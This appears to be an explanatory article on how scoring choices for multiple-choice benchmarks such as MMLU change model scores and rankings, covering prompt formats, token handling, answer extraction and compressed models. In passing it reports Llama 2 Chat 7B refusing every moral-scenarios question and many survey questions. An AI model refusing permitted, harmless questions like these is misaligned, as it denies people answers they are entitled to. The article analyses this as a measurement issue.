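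The method of averaging can also shift a score, even when the prompt and scoring rule are the same. The leaderboard took the plain average of the 57 subject scores, but the official MMLU score is the share of all questions answered correctly. The smallest subjects have 100 questions, and each of those questions counts about two and a half times as much in the plain average as in the official score. Biderman and colleagues report that the choice of average can move results by several points.

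The other detail is how a program handles prompts that are too long for the model. Meta's engineer explained that the LLaMA test cut these prompts from the left, so the score depended on how many tokens the model could read. Another user warned that cutting from the right removes the question.

Francis Yao, whose post had drawn attention to the low LLaMA scores, wrote a fourth program, which had the models generate their answers. According to a user in the thread, LLaMA-65B scored about 63% with it and Falcon-40B scored 49%. Hugging Face's team objected that Yao's program did not follow the original method because it ignored the probabilities of the options.

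### HELM's choice in 2024

In 2024 Stanford published a new MMLU leaderboard, which Mai and Liang describe in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*. The leaderboard again requires the model to write the letter. Mai and Liang's reason is that many companies' interfaces, including Anthropic's for Claude 3, don't reveal token probabilities.

Mai and Liang wanted to use the same prompt for every model but couldn't. Anthropic's interface rejected prompts for Claude 2 that weren't laid out as a conversation. Claude 3 answered in complete sentences, even after five examples that ended in a single letter, so they added the instruction "Answer with only a single letter." Otherwise, Claude 3 would have lost points under the scoring rule for its style, but the other models' prompts didn't include this instruction.

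They then compared their scores for 25 models with the scores that the developers had reported. All eight closed models scored 1.4 to 5.0 points lower on HELM. Of the 17 open models, 16 came within 1.8 points of the reported score, and Mistral-7B scored 3.5 points lower. Some developers had used unusual prompts, and many had not published theirs, so the comparison cannot show why the closed models had larger drops.

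The differences were large enough to change how models ranked. Anthropic had reported 78.5% for Claude 2.1, one percentage point more than Alibaba reported for Qwen1.5-72B. On HELM, Claude 2.1 scored 73.5% and Qwen1.5-72B scored 77.4%.

### Chat templates

Most of the models in the 2023 dispute were base models. Chat models also learn from conversations in which special tokens mark the start and end of each speaker's turn. A chat template adds these tokens to a prompt in a fixed pattern. The last special token opens the model's turn, so the next token is the first one in its reply and may not be an answer letter.

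In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) tested how much this matters by scoring one model in four ways on the same 1,000 MMLU questions. The records list the model as Alibaba's Qwen3-14B.

| Prompt | How the program found the answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Chat template, no solved examples | Written answer | 77.20% |
| Chat template, five solved examples | Written answer | 75.20% |
| Plain prompt, five solved examples | Likelihood of each option | 75.80% |
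| Chat template | Probabilities of the letters at the first position of the reply | 21.10% |

The first three scores are within 2 points of each other, and the fourth, 21.10%, is below the 25% that random guessing would give. The model could clearly answer many of the questions, so the fourth score is not a useful measure of its knowledge. The scoring program required replies to begin with a letter, and the template did not reliably produce such replies.

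This kind of failure is easy to miss because letter scoring always produces an answer. One of the four letters always has the highest probability, even if all four are very unlikely. If a program instead reads the text a model writes and finds a sentence where it expects a letter, it can record that it found no answer. With letter scoring, the only sign of trouble is a low score, which a weak model would also get.

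Verma repeated the comparison between written answers and letter probabilities on two other models. The gap was 12.6 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.6 points for Mistral-7B, compared with 56 points for the Qwen model. The plan for these later runs specified 500 questions, so a gap of 1.6 points could easily be due to chance.

Verma did not find out why the gaps differ so much, but suggests possible reasons, including where each template places the answer, how the model splits the letters into tokens, and how its later training shaped its replies. Reasoning may also play a part, because a model that starts with reasoning is unlikely to put a letter first. In a separate test on mathematics problems, Verma limited Qwen3-8B to 256 tokens with its reasoning mode on, and it used all of them on reasoning without reaching an answer.

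The prompt can make the first position of the reply more suitable for scoring. The program described in the *LFM2 Technical Report* presents the five solved examples as earlier turns of the conversation, so five replies in the expected form precede the model's own. Another method is to write the start of the reply for the model. *Mind the Gap* (2025) instructs chat models to answer only in the form "Answer: X", places "Answer:" after the marker that opens the model's turn, and then reads the probabilities of the letters. The scorer must still decide how to handle the space after the colon.

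### The space before the letter

Many vocabularies have separate tokens for a letter on its own and for the same letter with a space in front of it. In Llama 3.1's vocabulary, "D" is token 35 and " D" is token 423. They look almost the same to a reader, but the model gives each its own logit. A prompt can therefore end in one of two ways:

- The prompt ends with "Answer:" and the program compares " A", " B", " C" and " D".
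- The prompt ends with "Answer: ", including the space, and the program compares "A", "B", "C" and "D".

There are reasonable arguments for scoring the answer letters with or without a leading space. Without the space, the letter tokens are the same ones that mark the options in the prompt, so the model only has to repeat one of them. But tokenizing the complete text "Answer: D" gives " D" as the last token, so this is the form that would normally appear in the model's training text.

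*Mind the Gap* tested 15 models on MMLU with no solved examples, treating the space and the answer letter either as one token or as two. All 15 scored higher with one token, and the gain was statistically significant for 13 of them. The largest gain was about 2.5 points, for Llama 3.1 8B, which rose from 61.47% to 63.93%. The two best models swapped ranks.

| Model | Letter alone | Space and letter together |
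|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 82.31% | 82.60% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 81.93% | 83.24% |

The Llama model led by 0.38 points (about 53 questions) with the letter alone, but the Qwen model led by 0.64 points (about 90 questions) with the space included.

The paper reports its most striking difference, more than 11 points, for Qwen 2.5 72B on HellaSwag. The effect on MMLU is small but can still decide which of two close models ranks first.

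A test with numbered options supports the idea that the tokens are the cause. Llama 3.1 splits a space and a digit into two tokens, so with options numbered 1 to 4 the two methods give the model the same tokens, and Llama 3.1 8B scored 62.21% with both. With five solved examples and lettered options, including the space still raised its score from 63.90% to 65.78%. When the model reasoned step by step before answering, the gain was only about half a point and no longer significant, probably because its reasoning had already determined the answer.

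*Mind the Gap* recommends always treating the space and the letter as one token, and comparing models only on scores obtained that way. The harness already does something similar by moving a space at the end of the prompt to the start of the answer.

Published descriptions do not always make clear which method a test used. Hendrycks and colleagues write that their prompts end with "Answer: ", with a space inside the quotation marks. But *Mind the Gap* lists them among the researchers who treat the space and the letter as one token, and only the code can show which description is right.

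### The character between example questions

A few-shot prompt also needs a separator between solved examples. Meta's engineer used a blank line for LLaMA. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried 30 separators, including the newline character, the comma, "#" and "&", without changing anything else in the prompt. The table gives each model's best and worst MMLU scores and the separators that produced them.

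| Model | Best score | Worst score | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B Instruct | 51.99% (newline) | 33.68% (&) | 18.31 |
| Qwen2.5-7B Instruct | 65.02% (!) | 41.53% (#) | 23.49 |
| Gemma-2-9B Instruct | 60.16% (!) | 30.79% (?) | 29.37 |
| Llama-3.1-70B Instruct | 80.23% (!) | 64.18% (the closing bracket) | 16.05 |
| GPT-4o | 78.59% (@) | 32.97% (?) | 45.63 |

Su and colleagues report that by choosing the separator, they could put any model in the lead.

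These numbers are the extremes of 30 attempts, and most separators gave scores much closer together. GPT-4o averaged 69.3% with a standard deviation of 8.8 points, so its worst score was far outside the usual range. The four open models had standard deviations between 3.7 and 6.0 points, which is still enough to reorder models that are a few points apart. The effect also depends on the test. On ARC Challenge, the difference between the best and worst separator was 1.8 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 10.5 for Gemma-2-9B.

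Su and colleagues' test setup probably makes the effect larger. They put the examples and the question into a single user message and applied the chat template, to copy what ordinary users do rather than to get the highest scores. Llama-3.1-8B Instruct scored at most 51.99% this way. In *Mind the Gap*, the same model scored 68.73% with no solved examples when the program started the reply with "Answer:". Part of the separator's effect may therefore be to change whether the model answers in the expected form.

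Su and colleagues also looked for a cause inside the model. They used a simpler task, in which the prompt lists key-value pairs and the model has to find the value for one key. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy ranged from 0% to 95%, depending on the separator. Su and colleagues also measured how strongly the model's attention, the mechanism by which it draws on earlier tokens, focused on the right key. The attention score was 25% higher with a newline than with a space. This fits the idea that a good separator helps the model find the relevant part of the prompt, but a result from a different task does not prove that the same thing happens on MMLU.

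Su and colleagues' simplest remedy is to add a line at the start of the prompt that states what the separator is. Averaged over the 30 separators, this raised Qwen2.5-7B's MMLU score from 49.7% to 63.9%, but Llama-3.1-8B's score rose only from 39.8% to 42.7%. Training a small Llama model on conversations with random separators did not help. For a prompt without the extra line, they recommend a newline or "!" as the separator.

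Biderman and colleagues report that some people trained their models to match the Open LLM Leaderboard's format, including the separators in particular versions of the harness. This can raise a model's rank without improving its knowledge.

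## Small and heavily compressed models: when letters fail

Chat models such as Qwen3-14B can lose points under letter scoring because they open their replies with something other than a letter. Some smaller models have a more basic problem and cannot reliably connect an option to the letter beside it. Their letter scores can be close to chance even when answer-text scoring shows that they have learned something.

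### Tying an option to its letter

Letter scoring requires a model to find the best option and then give its letter. Robinson, Rytting and Wingate (2023), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*, call the ability to connect options with letters symbol binding. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) isolates this ability with questions that contain their own answer, such as "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?", followed by four colours marked A to D. A model can answer without knowing anything about corn, so a wrong letter suggests that it has trouble with the format.

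Robinson and colleagues found the problem in GPT-3. On a question with the options pizza, lollipop and French beans, GPT-3 chose A. When they reversed the order, it chose A again, although A now stood for French beans.

One test of symbol binding gives a model the same question with its options in every possible order, which takes 24 prompts for four options. The score is the share of prompts on which the model chooses its most frequent option, whatever letter that option has. A model that always chooses the same option scores 100%, even if that option is wrong, so the score does not depend on knowing the answer. A model that always chooses the letter A picks each option in 6 of the 24 orders and scores 25%, the lowest possible score.

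This test used 100 OpenBookQA questions and seven models. GPT-2, a version of GPT-2 trained further on code, and the smaller of two InstructGPT models all scored close to 25%. The larger InstructGPT model and Codex, OpenAI's model for writing programs, scored far higher, and GPT-3 scored about half as high as those two. Solved examples in the prompt raised the scores.

Robinson and colleagues then compared accuracy under letter scoring and answer-text scoring, with five solved examples. The table shows accuracy in percent, and each answer-text figure is the best result from three scoring formulas.

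| Test | GPT-3, text | GPT-3, letters | InstructGPT, text | InstructGPT, letters | Codex, text | Codex, letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 57.4 | 41.4 | 58.4 | 77.4 | 65.6 | 83.0 |
| StoryCloze (story endings) | 76.4 | 70.8 | 82.4 | 97.6 | 84.0 | 97.4 |
| RACE, middle school | 57.2 | 50.2 | 66.8 | 89.6 | 67.0 | 89.2 |

OpenAI made InstructGPT and Codex by training GPT-3 further. On OpenBookQA, the extra training for InstructGPT raised the text score by 1 point and the letter score by 36, so most of the letter gain probably came from using the format better. Robinson and colleagues suspect that training on code helps, because programs constantly use short names to stand for longer values. Training on code cannot be enough by itself, since GPT-2 did not clearly improve after it.

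Researchers can also look for symbol binding inside a model. A model holds a long list of numbers for each token and updates it at every layer. Researchers can fit a linear probe, a simple formula that uses weighted sums of these numbers to predict something, such as which option is correct. If the probe predicts well on new questions, the numbers contain that information in an easily readable form.

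Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, fitted probes to two models, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Right after the last option, a probe could predict which option the model would choose. Probes could identify the letter only in later layers, at the words just before the answer. When Wong and colleagues reassigned the letters but left the options in place, the probe after the last option still found the chosen option but no longer its letter. The two models apparently choose an option first and look up its letter afterwards, so a model could still choose an option after losing the ability to match it to its letter.

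### A model that chose A on 98.6% of questions

*Capability-Stratified Degradation in Ternary Language Models* (Malik, Devan and Mehra, 2026) describes Cloe, a compressed version of Qwen3.5-0.8B, an Alibaba model with 752 million parameters. The compression rounds every weight in the model's 186 linear layers to $-s$, 0 or $s$, where $s$ is the average size of the weights. If $s$ is 0.02, a weight of 0.015 becomes 0.02, a weight of 0.005 becomes 0, and a weight of −0.07 becomes −0.02.

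A weight with three possible values needs about 1.58 bits, compared with 16 in the original model. The table that turns tokens into numbers holds about a third of the parameters and stayed at 16 bits, so the whole model averages 6.47 bits per parameter. Malik and colleagues trained the model on 72.4 million tokens during the conversion to help it adjust to the rounding.

Cloe scored 22.97% on MMLU by letters, below the 25% expected from guessing. Malik and colleagues then counted its answers.

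| Model | A | B | C | D | Letter score | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 301 | 2,914 | 2,524 | 8,303 | 44.72% | 43.76% |
| Cloe | 13,852 | 113 | 14 | 63 | 22.97% | 26.68% |
| Cloe after fine-tuning | 6,801 | 2,505 | 1,248 | 3,488 | 24.31% | 26.19% |

Cloe chose A on 13,852 of the 14,042 questions. A model that always chose A would score the share of questions whose correct answer is A, so Cloe's 22.97% mostly reflects how often A is correct on MMLU. After fine-tuning (further training on examples), Cloe chose A on fewer than half the questions, but its score rose by only 1.3 points and stayed below 25%.

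The original model also chose letters unevenly, picking D on 59% of the questions and A on 2%. Cloe's results imply that A is correct on at least 3,000 questions, so the original must have missed at least 2,700 of them. Its score of 44.72% may therefore understate what it had learned.

### Checking whether the knowledge was still there

A model that always chooses A might still rank the right option first if the program scores the options' text. Malik and colleagues therefore switched to answer-text scoring, with a correction for length, and added two conditions that a score had to meet before they counted it as evidence of ability:

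- Accuracy must exceed both the chance level and the score from always giving the most common answer, by at least two standard errors. (A standard error is the typical size of the random error in a score.)
- Balanced accuracy must exceed the chance level by at least two standard errors. Balanced accuracy is the model's accuracy on the questions with each correct label, averaged over the labels.

On BoolQ, the test of yes-or-no questions, Cloe and the original both scored 62.7% because both answered every question with the same word, which was the correct one for that share of the questions. Their balanced accuracy was 50%, because they got every question with that answer right and every other question wrong.

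Ten tests met both conditions, including reading comprehension, everyday physical reasoning and easy science. On these, Cloe kept 77.1% of the original's score on average. Without the conditions, such ratios can be meaningless. On CB, a small test of whether one statement follows from another, Cloe's score was 540% of the original's because the original had scored only 8.9%.

MMLU did not meet the conditions. Under answer-text scoring, Cloe scored 27.3% and the original model 27.0%, both below the 31.7% that always giving the most common answer would have scored. Answer-text scoring therefore could not show whether Cloe had lost anything.

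Malik and colleagues then trained a linear probe on each model's last-layer activations for 8,000 MMLU training questions and tested it on the full test set. The probe found the correct answer to 43.76% of the questions for the original model but only 26.19% for the fine-tuned Cloe. They had also checked the method on artificial data, where the probe scored 100% when the data contained the answer and about chance when it did not.

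Even a score of 26.19% may be no better than always guessing the same letter. If A is the correct answer on about 23% of the questions, the other three letters are correct on an average of 25.7% each, so always guessing the most common letter would score at least 25.7%.

Malik and colleagues conclude that Cloe had largely lost the specialist knowledge that MMLU tests, rather than keeping it but failing to choose the right letter. The probe alone does not quite establish this, because it predicts the correct letter from the last layer. Wong and colleagues found that a model's choice of option is easiest to read in the middle layers, before the model looks up the letter, so a probe there might have found more of this knowledge in Cloe.

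Other results support the conclusion, though. On ARC Challenge, which was scored without letters, the original scored 38.5% and Cloe 27.1%, slightly below the 27.8% for always giving the most common answer. Cloe was also much worse at predicting ordinary text. The letters did fail, but fixing them would probably have recovered little on MMLU, because most of the knowledge was gone too. Malik and colleagues can't tell how much of the loss came from the rounding and how much from the short training that followed.

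### The original model's two scores

The original scored 44.72% on MMLU by letters and 27.0% by answer text, probably on different sets of questions. The letter counts add up to 14,042, the full test set. Malik and colleagues don't report the number of questions for the text scores, but almost all of those scores are multiples of a third of a percentage point, which is what a sample of 300 questions would produce (27.0% is 81 out of 300). The ARC Challenge scores instead fit 299 questions, the size of that test's validation set.

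With 300 questions, a score of 27.0% has a standard error of 2.6 points, so sampling error is very unlikely to explain a 17.7-point gap. But the paper does not describe how the questions were chosen, and some MMLU subjects are much harder than others.

A comparison on identical questions makes a gap of this size plausible. In *Models Know Models Best*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026) scored 22 models on the full MMLU test set by letters and by answer text, with no solved examples. Qwen3-0.6B, a slightly smaller model from the same family, scored 43.0% by letters and 31.0% by answer text. Its base version scored 51.3% and 33.6%. These small models did better with letters, so switching to answer-text scoring does not always reveal knowledge that letter scoring missed.

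### OLMES: run both methods and keep the better score

No single method suits every model, so *OLMES*, the 2024 standard by Gu and colleagues, uses two. The tester runs each multiple-choice test by letters and by answer text, with the same five solved examples every time, and reports the higher score.

Gu and colleagues support the rule with training results for OLMo-7B-0424, an open model from their institute, the Allen Institute for AI. Early in training, its letter score on MMLU was at chance while its text score was already rising. After about 400 billion tokens of training text, the letter score began to climb and soon passed the text score, which levelled off.

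Gu and colleagues also compared finished models. The table shows MMLU scores, in percent, for seven of their 15 base models, taken from their detailed results, with each model's rank among the 15 in brackets.

| Model | Letters | Answer text | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | 79.8 (1) | 60.7 (1) | 79.8 (1) |
| Llama3-8B | 66.6 (2) | 51.1 (2) | 66.6 (2) |
| OLMo-7B-0424 | 54.4 (5) | 42.4 (6) | 54.4 (5) |
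| Llama2-7B | 46.2 (6) | 44.4 (5) | 46.2 (6) |
| Falcon-7B | 28.0 (11) | 42.1 (7) | 42.1 (7) |
| OLMo-7B | 28.3 (10) | 40.5 (9) | 40.5 (9) |
| StableLM2-1.6B | 40.4 (7) | 37.1 (12) | 40.4 (10) |

Size is only part of the explanation. StableLM2, with 1.6 billion parameters, could use letters, while Falcon, with about 7 billion, scored close to chance. OLMo-7B-0424 scored 26.1 points higher than the same-sized, older OLMo-7B by letters, but only 1.9 points higher by answer text. The title of the institute's blog post announcing the newer model gave a 24-point improvement on MMLU. Much of that improvement probably came from learning the letter format, although answer-text scoring may miss some real progress because it never lets the model compare the options.

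The better method also depends on the test and the prompt. Across Lee and colleagues' 22 models, letter scoring averaged 63.6% on MMLU and text scoring 40.1%. On HellaSwag, where each option continues a passage, text scoring averaged 70.8% and letter scoring 34.4%. The base model Llama-3.2-1B scored 42.3% on MMLU by letters and 34.1% by text with no solved examples. With five examples, its letter score fell to 33.4% and its text score rose to 36.9%. The *OLMES* rule would therefore keep the five-example text score, although the model's letter score without examples was higher.

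### What recent model reports do

*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on the Allen Institute's next generation of models, follows *OLMES* and keeps the better of the letter and answer-text scores. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, do the same for most multiple-choice tests but score MMLU by letters only, to save computing time. Letter scoring needs one model run per question, while answer-text scoring needs at least one per option. Malik and colleagues chose answer text for all their main results.

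The shortcut in *OPEN-1B* makes its comparison of Open-1B with OLMo 2 1B on MMLU almost uninformative about what either model knows. Open-1B scored 25.9% and OLMo 2 1B scored 26.9%, both close to chance. OLMo 2 1B had trained on 4 trillion tokens, ten times as many as OLMo-7B-0424 needed before its letter score began to rise, so the amount of training text alone does not determine when a model learns the format.

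Open-1B appears to be 10 points better than the other model on ARC Challenge, scoring 36.2% against 26.1%, although it is far behind on HellaSwag and most other tests. The 26.1% looks like a letter score, because OLMo-1B, an earlier model of similar size, scored 25.3% by letters and 38.6% by answer text in Gu and colleagues' tests. Donaghy and colleagues probably compared the better of two scores for their own model with a letter score for the other. Readers could easily mistake the 10-point lead for a real difference.

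### Does keeping the better score favour some models?

In Gu and colleagues' results, averaged over their ten tests, the rule raised the scores of nine of the 15 models by 0.2 points or less compared with answer text alone. The other six gained between 1.7 and 10.6 points, and all six could use letters on most of the tests. Llama2-13B led OLMo-7B-0424 by 3.4 points when scored on answer text alone but trailed it by 1.5 points under the rule.

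Scoring every model with one method also favours some of them, often by a larger margin. Scoring by letters alone would cut Falcon-7B's average from 66.9% to 33.8%, and scoring by answer text alone would cut Llama3-70B's from 88.4% to 77.8%. On MMLU, the same four models lead in the same order under all three approaches. The changes are in the middle of the table, where StableLM2 ranks 7th by letters, 12th by answer text and 10th under the rule.

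Keeping the higher of two scores also inflates the result by chance. OpenBookQA has 500 questions, so a score near 50% has a standard error of 2.2 points. If a model were equally good under both methods and the two random errors were independent, the higher score would exceed its true accuracy by 1.3 points on average. The effect shrinks when one method is clearly better, as it is for most models. The rule is therefore reasonable for estimating how well a model can do, but a gap between a letter score and a text score is weak evidence of a gap in knowledge. Gu and colleagues mark the scores that come from letters, and publishing both scores would make the comparison clearer.

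Lee and colleagues choose the method separately for each question, using a small model trained to predict which one will work better. They report that this raised Llama-3.2-1B's score on HellaSwag from 62.7% by answer text to 71.8%, and on PIQA, a test of physical common sense with two options per question, from 76.7% to 88.4%.

These gains are probably not real. Lee and colleagues list the position of the answer among the small model's inputs. If this means the correct answer, the small model can learn to choose letter scoring whenever the letter the language model usually picks is correct. Llama-3.2-1B scored 25.1% on HellaSwag by letters, about what it would get by always choosing the same letter. Using letters for that quarter of the questions and answer text for the rest would give 25 + 0.75 × 62.7, or 72.0%. The same calculation for PIQA gives 50 + 0.5 × 76.7, or 88.3%. Both results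 are within 0.2 points of the reported scores.

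## Chat models: the top-ranked letter against the written answer

Small models can do badly under letter scoring because they cannot connect a letter to its option. Most chat models can make that connection, but they are trained to converse, and conversational replies rarely open with a bare letter. A reply may open with "Sure", a refusal, or several paragraphs of reasoning. Letter scoring still compares the probabilities of A, B, C and D at the first position of the reply, so the top-ranked letter can differ from the answer a user would read.

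The two can differ because a model can reach an answer in many ways. Let $q$ be the prompt and $r$ any text the model might write before its answer letter. The probability that the reply chooses C is:

$$P(\text{reply chooses C} \mid q) = \sum_{r} P(r \mid q)\, P(\text{C} \mid q, r)$$

Letter scoring uses only the term in which $r$ is empty, so the letter comes first. In the invented question from earlier, C had a probability of 0.25 as the first token, A had 0.20 and "The" had 0.40. Suppose "The" always continues as "The correct answer is", and the next token is then A with probability 0.60 and C with probability 0.30. These replies add 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.24 to A and 0.12 to C, so A reaches 0.44 and C reaches 0.37. Letter scoring picks C, which is correct, but greedy decoding produces "The correct answer is A", which is marked wrong.

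### How often the letter and the reply differ

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, measured this difference in six chat models: the 7B, 13B and 70B versions of Meta's Llama 2 Chat, two versions of Mistral-7B Instruct, and Mixtral 8x7B Instruct. For each question, they compared the most probable option letter at the first position with the option the model chose in its written reply. They trained a copy of Mistral-7B to identify the chosen option in each reply. On survey replies labelled by people, it identified the right option 99% of the time, compared with 55% for a simple text search.

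They tried four instructions. The loosest asked the model to select one option, the second to give only a single letter, and the third to start the answer with a single letter. The fourth showed a template that ended in "Answer: C".

The first test used 414 questions about public issues from Pew Research Center surveys. These have no correct answers, so the test measured only how often the top-ranked letter and the written answer differed. They differed on 66.2% of the questions for Llama 2 Chat 7B and on 13.3% for the 70B version. Stricter instructions lowered the mismatch for five of the six models. Refusals caused part of the mismatch, since Llama 2 Chat 7B declined to answer up to 51.4% of the questions, but a considerable part remained when refusals were excluded.

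The template unexpectedly made C the 70B model's most probable letter on about 85% of the questions, compared with 32.1% when the instruction asked the model to start with a letter. Its written answers were spread more evenly. The example letter had apparently raised the probability of C at the first position without changing the written answers as much.

On MMLU, Wang and colleagues used the instruction to give only a single letter and no solved examples.

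| Model | Letter and reply differ | Written-answer score | Letter score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat 7B | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama 2 Chat 13B | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Llama 2 Chat 70B | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| Mistral-7B Instruct v0.1 | 15.1% | 52.0% | 51.2% |
| Mistral-7B Instruct v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6% | 53.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |

The two methods' scores differ much less than their answers do. Mixtral's scores are 0.4 points apart, although the methods gave different answers on 9% of the questions. In many of these mismatches, both answers are wrong. Others cancel out because each method is sometimes right where the other is wrong.

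Letter scoring gave the lower score for all six models, but it can also hide a failure. Llama 2 Chat 7B refused every question in MMLU's moral scenarios subject, so its written answers scored zero there, even though letter scoring recorded an answer to each question.

*Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) added Google's Gemma-7B Instruct, which scored 50.8% on MMLU by its written answers and 30.2% by its top-ranked letter. Gemma usually opened its reply with "Answer:", so the letter was the third token, and the Llama 2 models opened with a space, so the letter was the second. Reading the letter at those positions made the choices slightly more stable under small changes to the prompt, but still less stable than the written answers. The written-answer score also depends on the program that reads the answers. The paper gives Llama 2 Chat 7B a written-answer score of 43.1%, compared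 with 41.0% in the first paper, with the same letter score and mismatch rate.

### A second study with different disagreements

Lyu, Wu and Aji (2024), in *Beyond Probabilities*, ran a similar comparison on ten models, half of them base models or close to it. They scored the letters after a prompt ending in "The correct answer is", and separately scored the full text of each option with all the options still in the prompt. They then compared the top choice from each method with the model's written answer. The table gives MMLU results for five of the ten models, in percent.

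| Model | Letter agrees with reply | Option text agrees with reply | Written-answer score | Letter score | Option-text score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-1-7B | 25.2 | 23.9 | 37.1 | 24.8 | 29.0 |
| Mistral-7B Instruct | 39.2 | 56.1 | 47.2 | 36.2 | 53.5 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 69.3 | 26.5 | 32.6 | 31.8 | 41.6 |
| LLaMA-2-7B Chat | 81.4 | 53.9 | 40.0 | 41.3 | 46.3 |
| LLaMA-2-70B Chat | 84.5 | 71.6 | 55.5 | 56.6 | 61.2 |

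Two methods that each picked one of four options at random would agree on 25% of the questions, so LLaMA-1-7B's top-ranked letter was almost no help in predicting its written answer. LLaMA-2-7B scored nine points higher by option text than by its written answers, but the two methods chose the same option on barely a quarter of the questions.

The two studies report very different agreement rates for some models. The top-ranked letter matched the written answer of LLaMA-2-7B Chat on 81.4% of questions in Lyu and colleagues' test but on only 48.6% in Wang and colleagues' test. For Mistral-7B Instruct, agreement was 39.2% in the first test and at least 84.9% in the second. The prompts probably explain much of this, because a letter is a more natural next token after "The correct answer is" than at the start of a reply. The studies also used different methods to interpret the written answers.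 A mismatch rate therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model.

Written answers don't always give the best score either. Tsvilodub, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested four models on irony, metaphor and other non-literal language in *Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust*. Letters gave the best results for three models, and written answers were slightly better for the fourth, GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct. Each type of language had only 20 to 40 items, so small differences in this test mean little.

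### Prompts that require a format

If a model doesn't begin its reply with a letter, the obvious remedy is to tell it how to answer. In *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025) tested how this affects the score. They ran eight chat models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters each, on OpenBookQA, ARC Challenge and MMLU-Redux, a corrected set of 5,700 MMLU questions. Four people then read 1,000 of the MMLU-Redux replies and recorded which option, if any, each reply gave.

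The table shows how well each automatic method agreed with these readers, measured by Cohen's kappa, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. xFinder is a pair of models that other researchers trained to find the chosen option in a reply.

| Method | No format required | Reasoning step by step | Fixed format, such as "Answer: C" | Solved examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
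| 18 search patterns | 90.7 | 84.3 | 97.9 | 97.3 |
| Letter probabilities | 74.7 | not tested | 94.1 | 90.4 |
| xFinder, 8 billion parameters | 95.8 | 89.7 | 98.4 | 97.3 |
| xFinder, 500 million parameters | 94.8 | 90.3 | 98.4 | 97.3 |
| Another human reader | 98.2 | 97.0 | 98.7 | 100.0 |

With a fixed format, every method came close to the human readers. Without one, the letter-probability method fell by almost 20 points. The search patterns and xFinder worked poorly on replies with step-by-step reasoning, but the human readers still agreed with each other about those replies.

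The prompt that fixes the reply format makes the answer easiest to find, but it can also make the model answer slightly worse. When xFinder extracted the answers, the models scored on average 1.7 points higher on MMLU-Redux with a prompt that left the format open. The difference was 2.5 points on science and mathematics questions, probably because the models could work through a calculation before answering. On humanities questions the two prompts gave similar scores. Molfese and colleagues limited replies to 512 tokens and tested no model above 8 billion parameters, so the difference could change for larger models that write long reasoning.

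### Extraction rules

The extraction rule can change the score even when the model's replies stay the same. Verma demonstrated this with Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems with numerical answers. Verma saved the model's replies and scored the same text with three rules.

| Extraction rule | Correct answers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Take the last number in the reply | 1,192 | 90.37% |
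| Take the number after a marker of four hash signs | 1,159 | 87.87% |
| Look for "answer is", "final answer" or a closing equals sign, then fall back on the last number | 720 | 54.59% |

The strict second rule missed replies that placed the final number somewhere other than right after the marker. The third rule, which looks more flexible, often picked up a number from the middle of the working. The model is the same in every row, and its highest score is 35.78 points above its lowest.

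GSM8K has no answer options, but rules that look for letters can fail in the same way. Molfese and colleagues describe a model that was asked which of four statements about a cubic function was true. It went through the statements one by one and wrote "the correct answer is" after each, naming A, B, C and D in turn. The true statement is A, so a rule that takes the first match marks the reply correct, and one that takes the last match marks it wrong. A human reader would say that the model had not chosen an answer.

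Using a language model to extract answers from the replies solves some of these problems and creates others. Molfese and colleagues made 1,000 replies in which the reasoning supported one option and the last line named another, and 1,000 replies that argued for several options. An extractor should label both types as having no valid answer. The larger xFinder model did so for 1.9% of the contradictory replies and 10.9% of those that argued for several options.

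The extractors also sometimes answered the question themselves. In one test, the researchers gave the larger xFinder ambiguous replies that did not choose an option. It named one anyway on 58.9% of the MMLU-Redux questions, and 68.2% of those options were correct, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. An extractor like this can raise a weak model's score by supplying knowledge the model lacks. The researchers wrote these replies to provoke the error, so it should be rarer in ordinary use.

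The length limit also affects the score, because a program can't extract an answer if the limit cuts off the reply before the model gives one. In a separate test of Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, Verma varied only the maximum reply length. The model scored 0.08% with a limit of 8 tokens, which cut off every reply; 51.55% with 256 tokens, which cut off 59.2% of them; and 93.18% with 1,024 tokens, which cut off 0.2%. Verma advises reporting the share of replies that reach the limit alongside any score from written answers.

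### The mixed rule

Liquid AI, which makes the LFM2 models, scores MMLU with the mixed rule described earlier, taking the top token if it is a letter and otherwise the most probable letter. It does this because, according to the *LFM2 Technical Report*, small models often fail a test because they don't answer in the expected form, so the score understates their ability. For other tests, Liquid AI wrote extraction rules that allow for the ways LFM2, Qwen3, Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and Granite 4.0 tend to write their answers.

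The result should be close to a plain letter score. The LFM2 report gives Qwen3-0.6B 44.93% on MMLU with five solved examples, and Lee and colleagues measured 43.0% by letters with no examples. For a model such as Llama-3.1-8B, whose top token was a letter on only 9.5% of MMLU questions in the prefilling study, the second step would decide more than 90% of the answers. Readers can't tell from the single score how often the model answered in the required form, but they could if the developer also published the share of questions that needed the second step.

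The second step also records an answer when the model refuses. If Llama 2 Chat 7B begins its reply to a moral scenario with "I cannot", the program ignores "I" and takes the top-ranked letter. This is reasonable if the score is meant to measure knowledge, but misleading if it is meant to measure the replies users receive.

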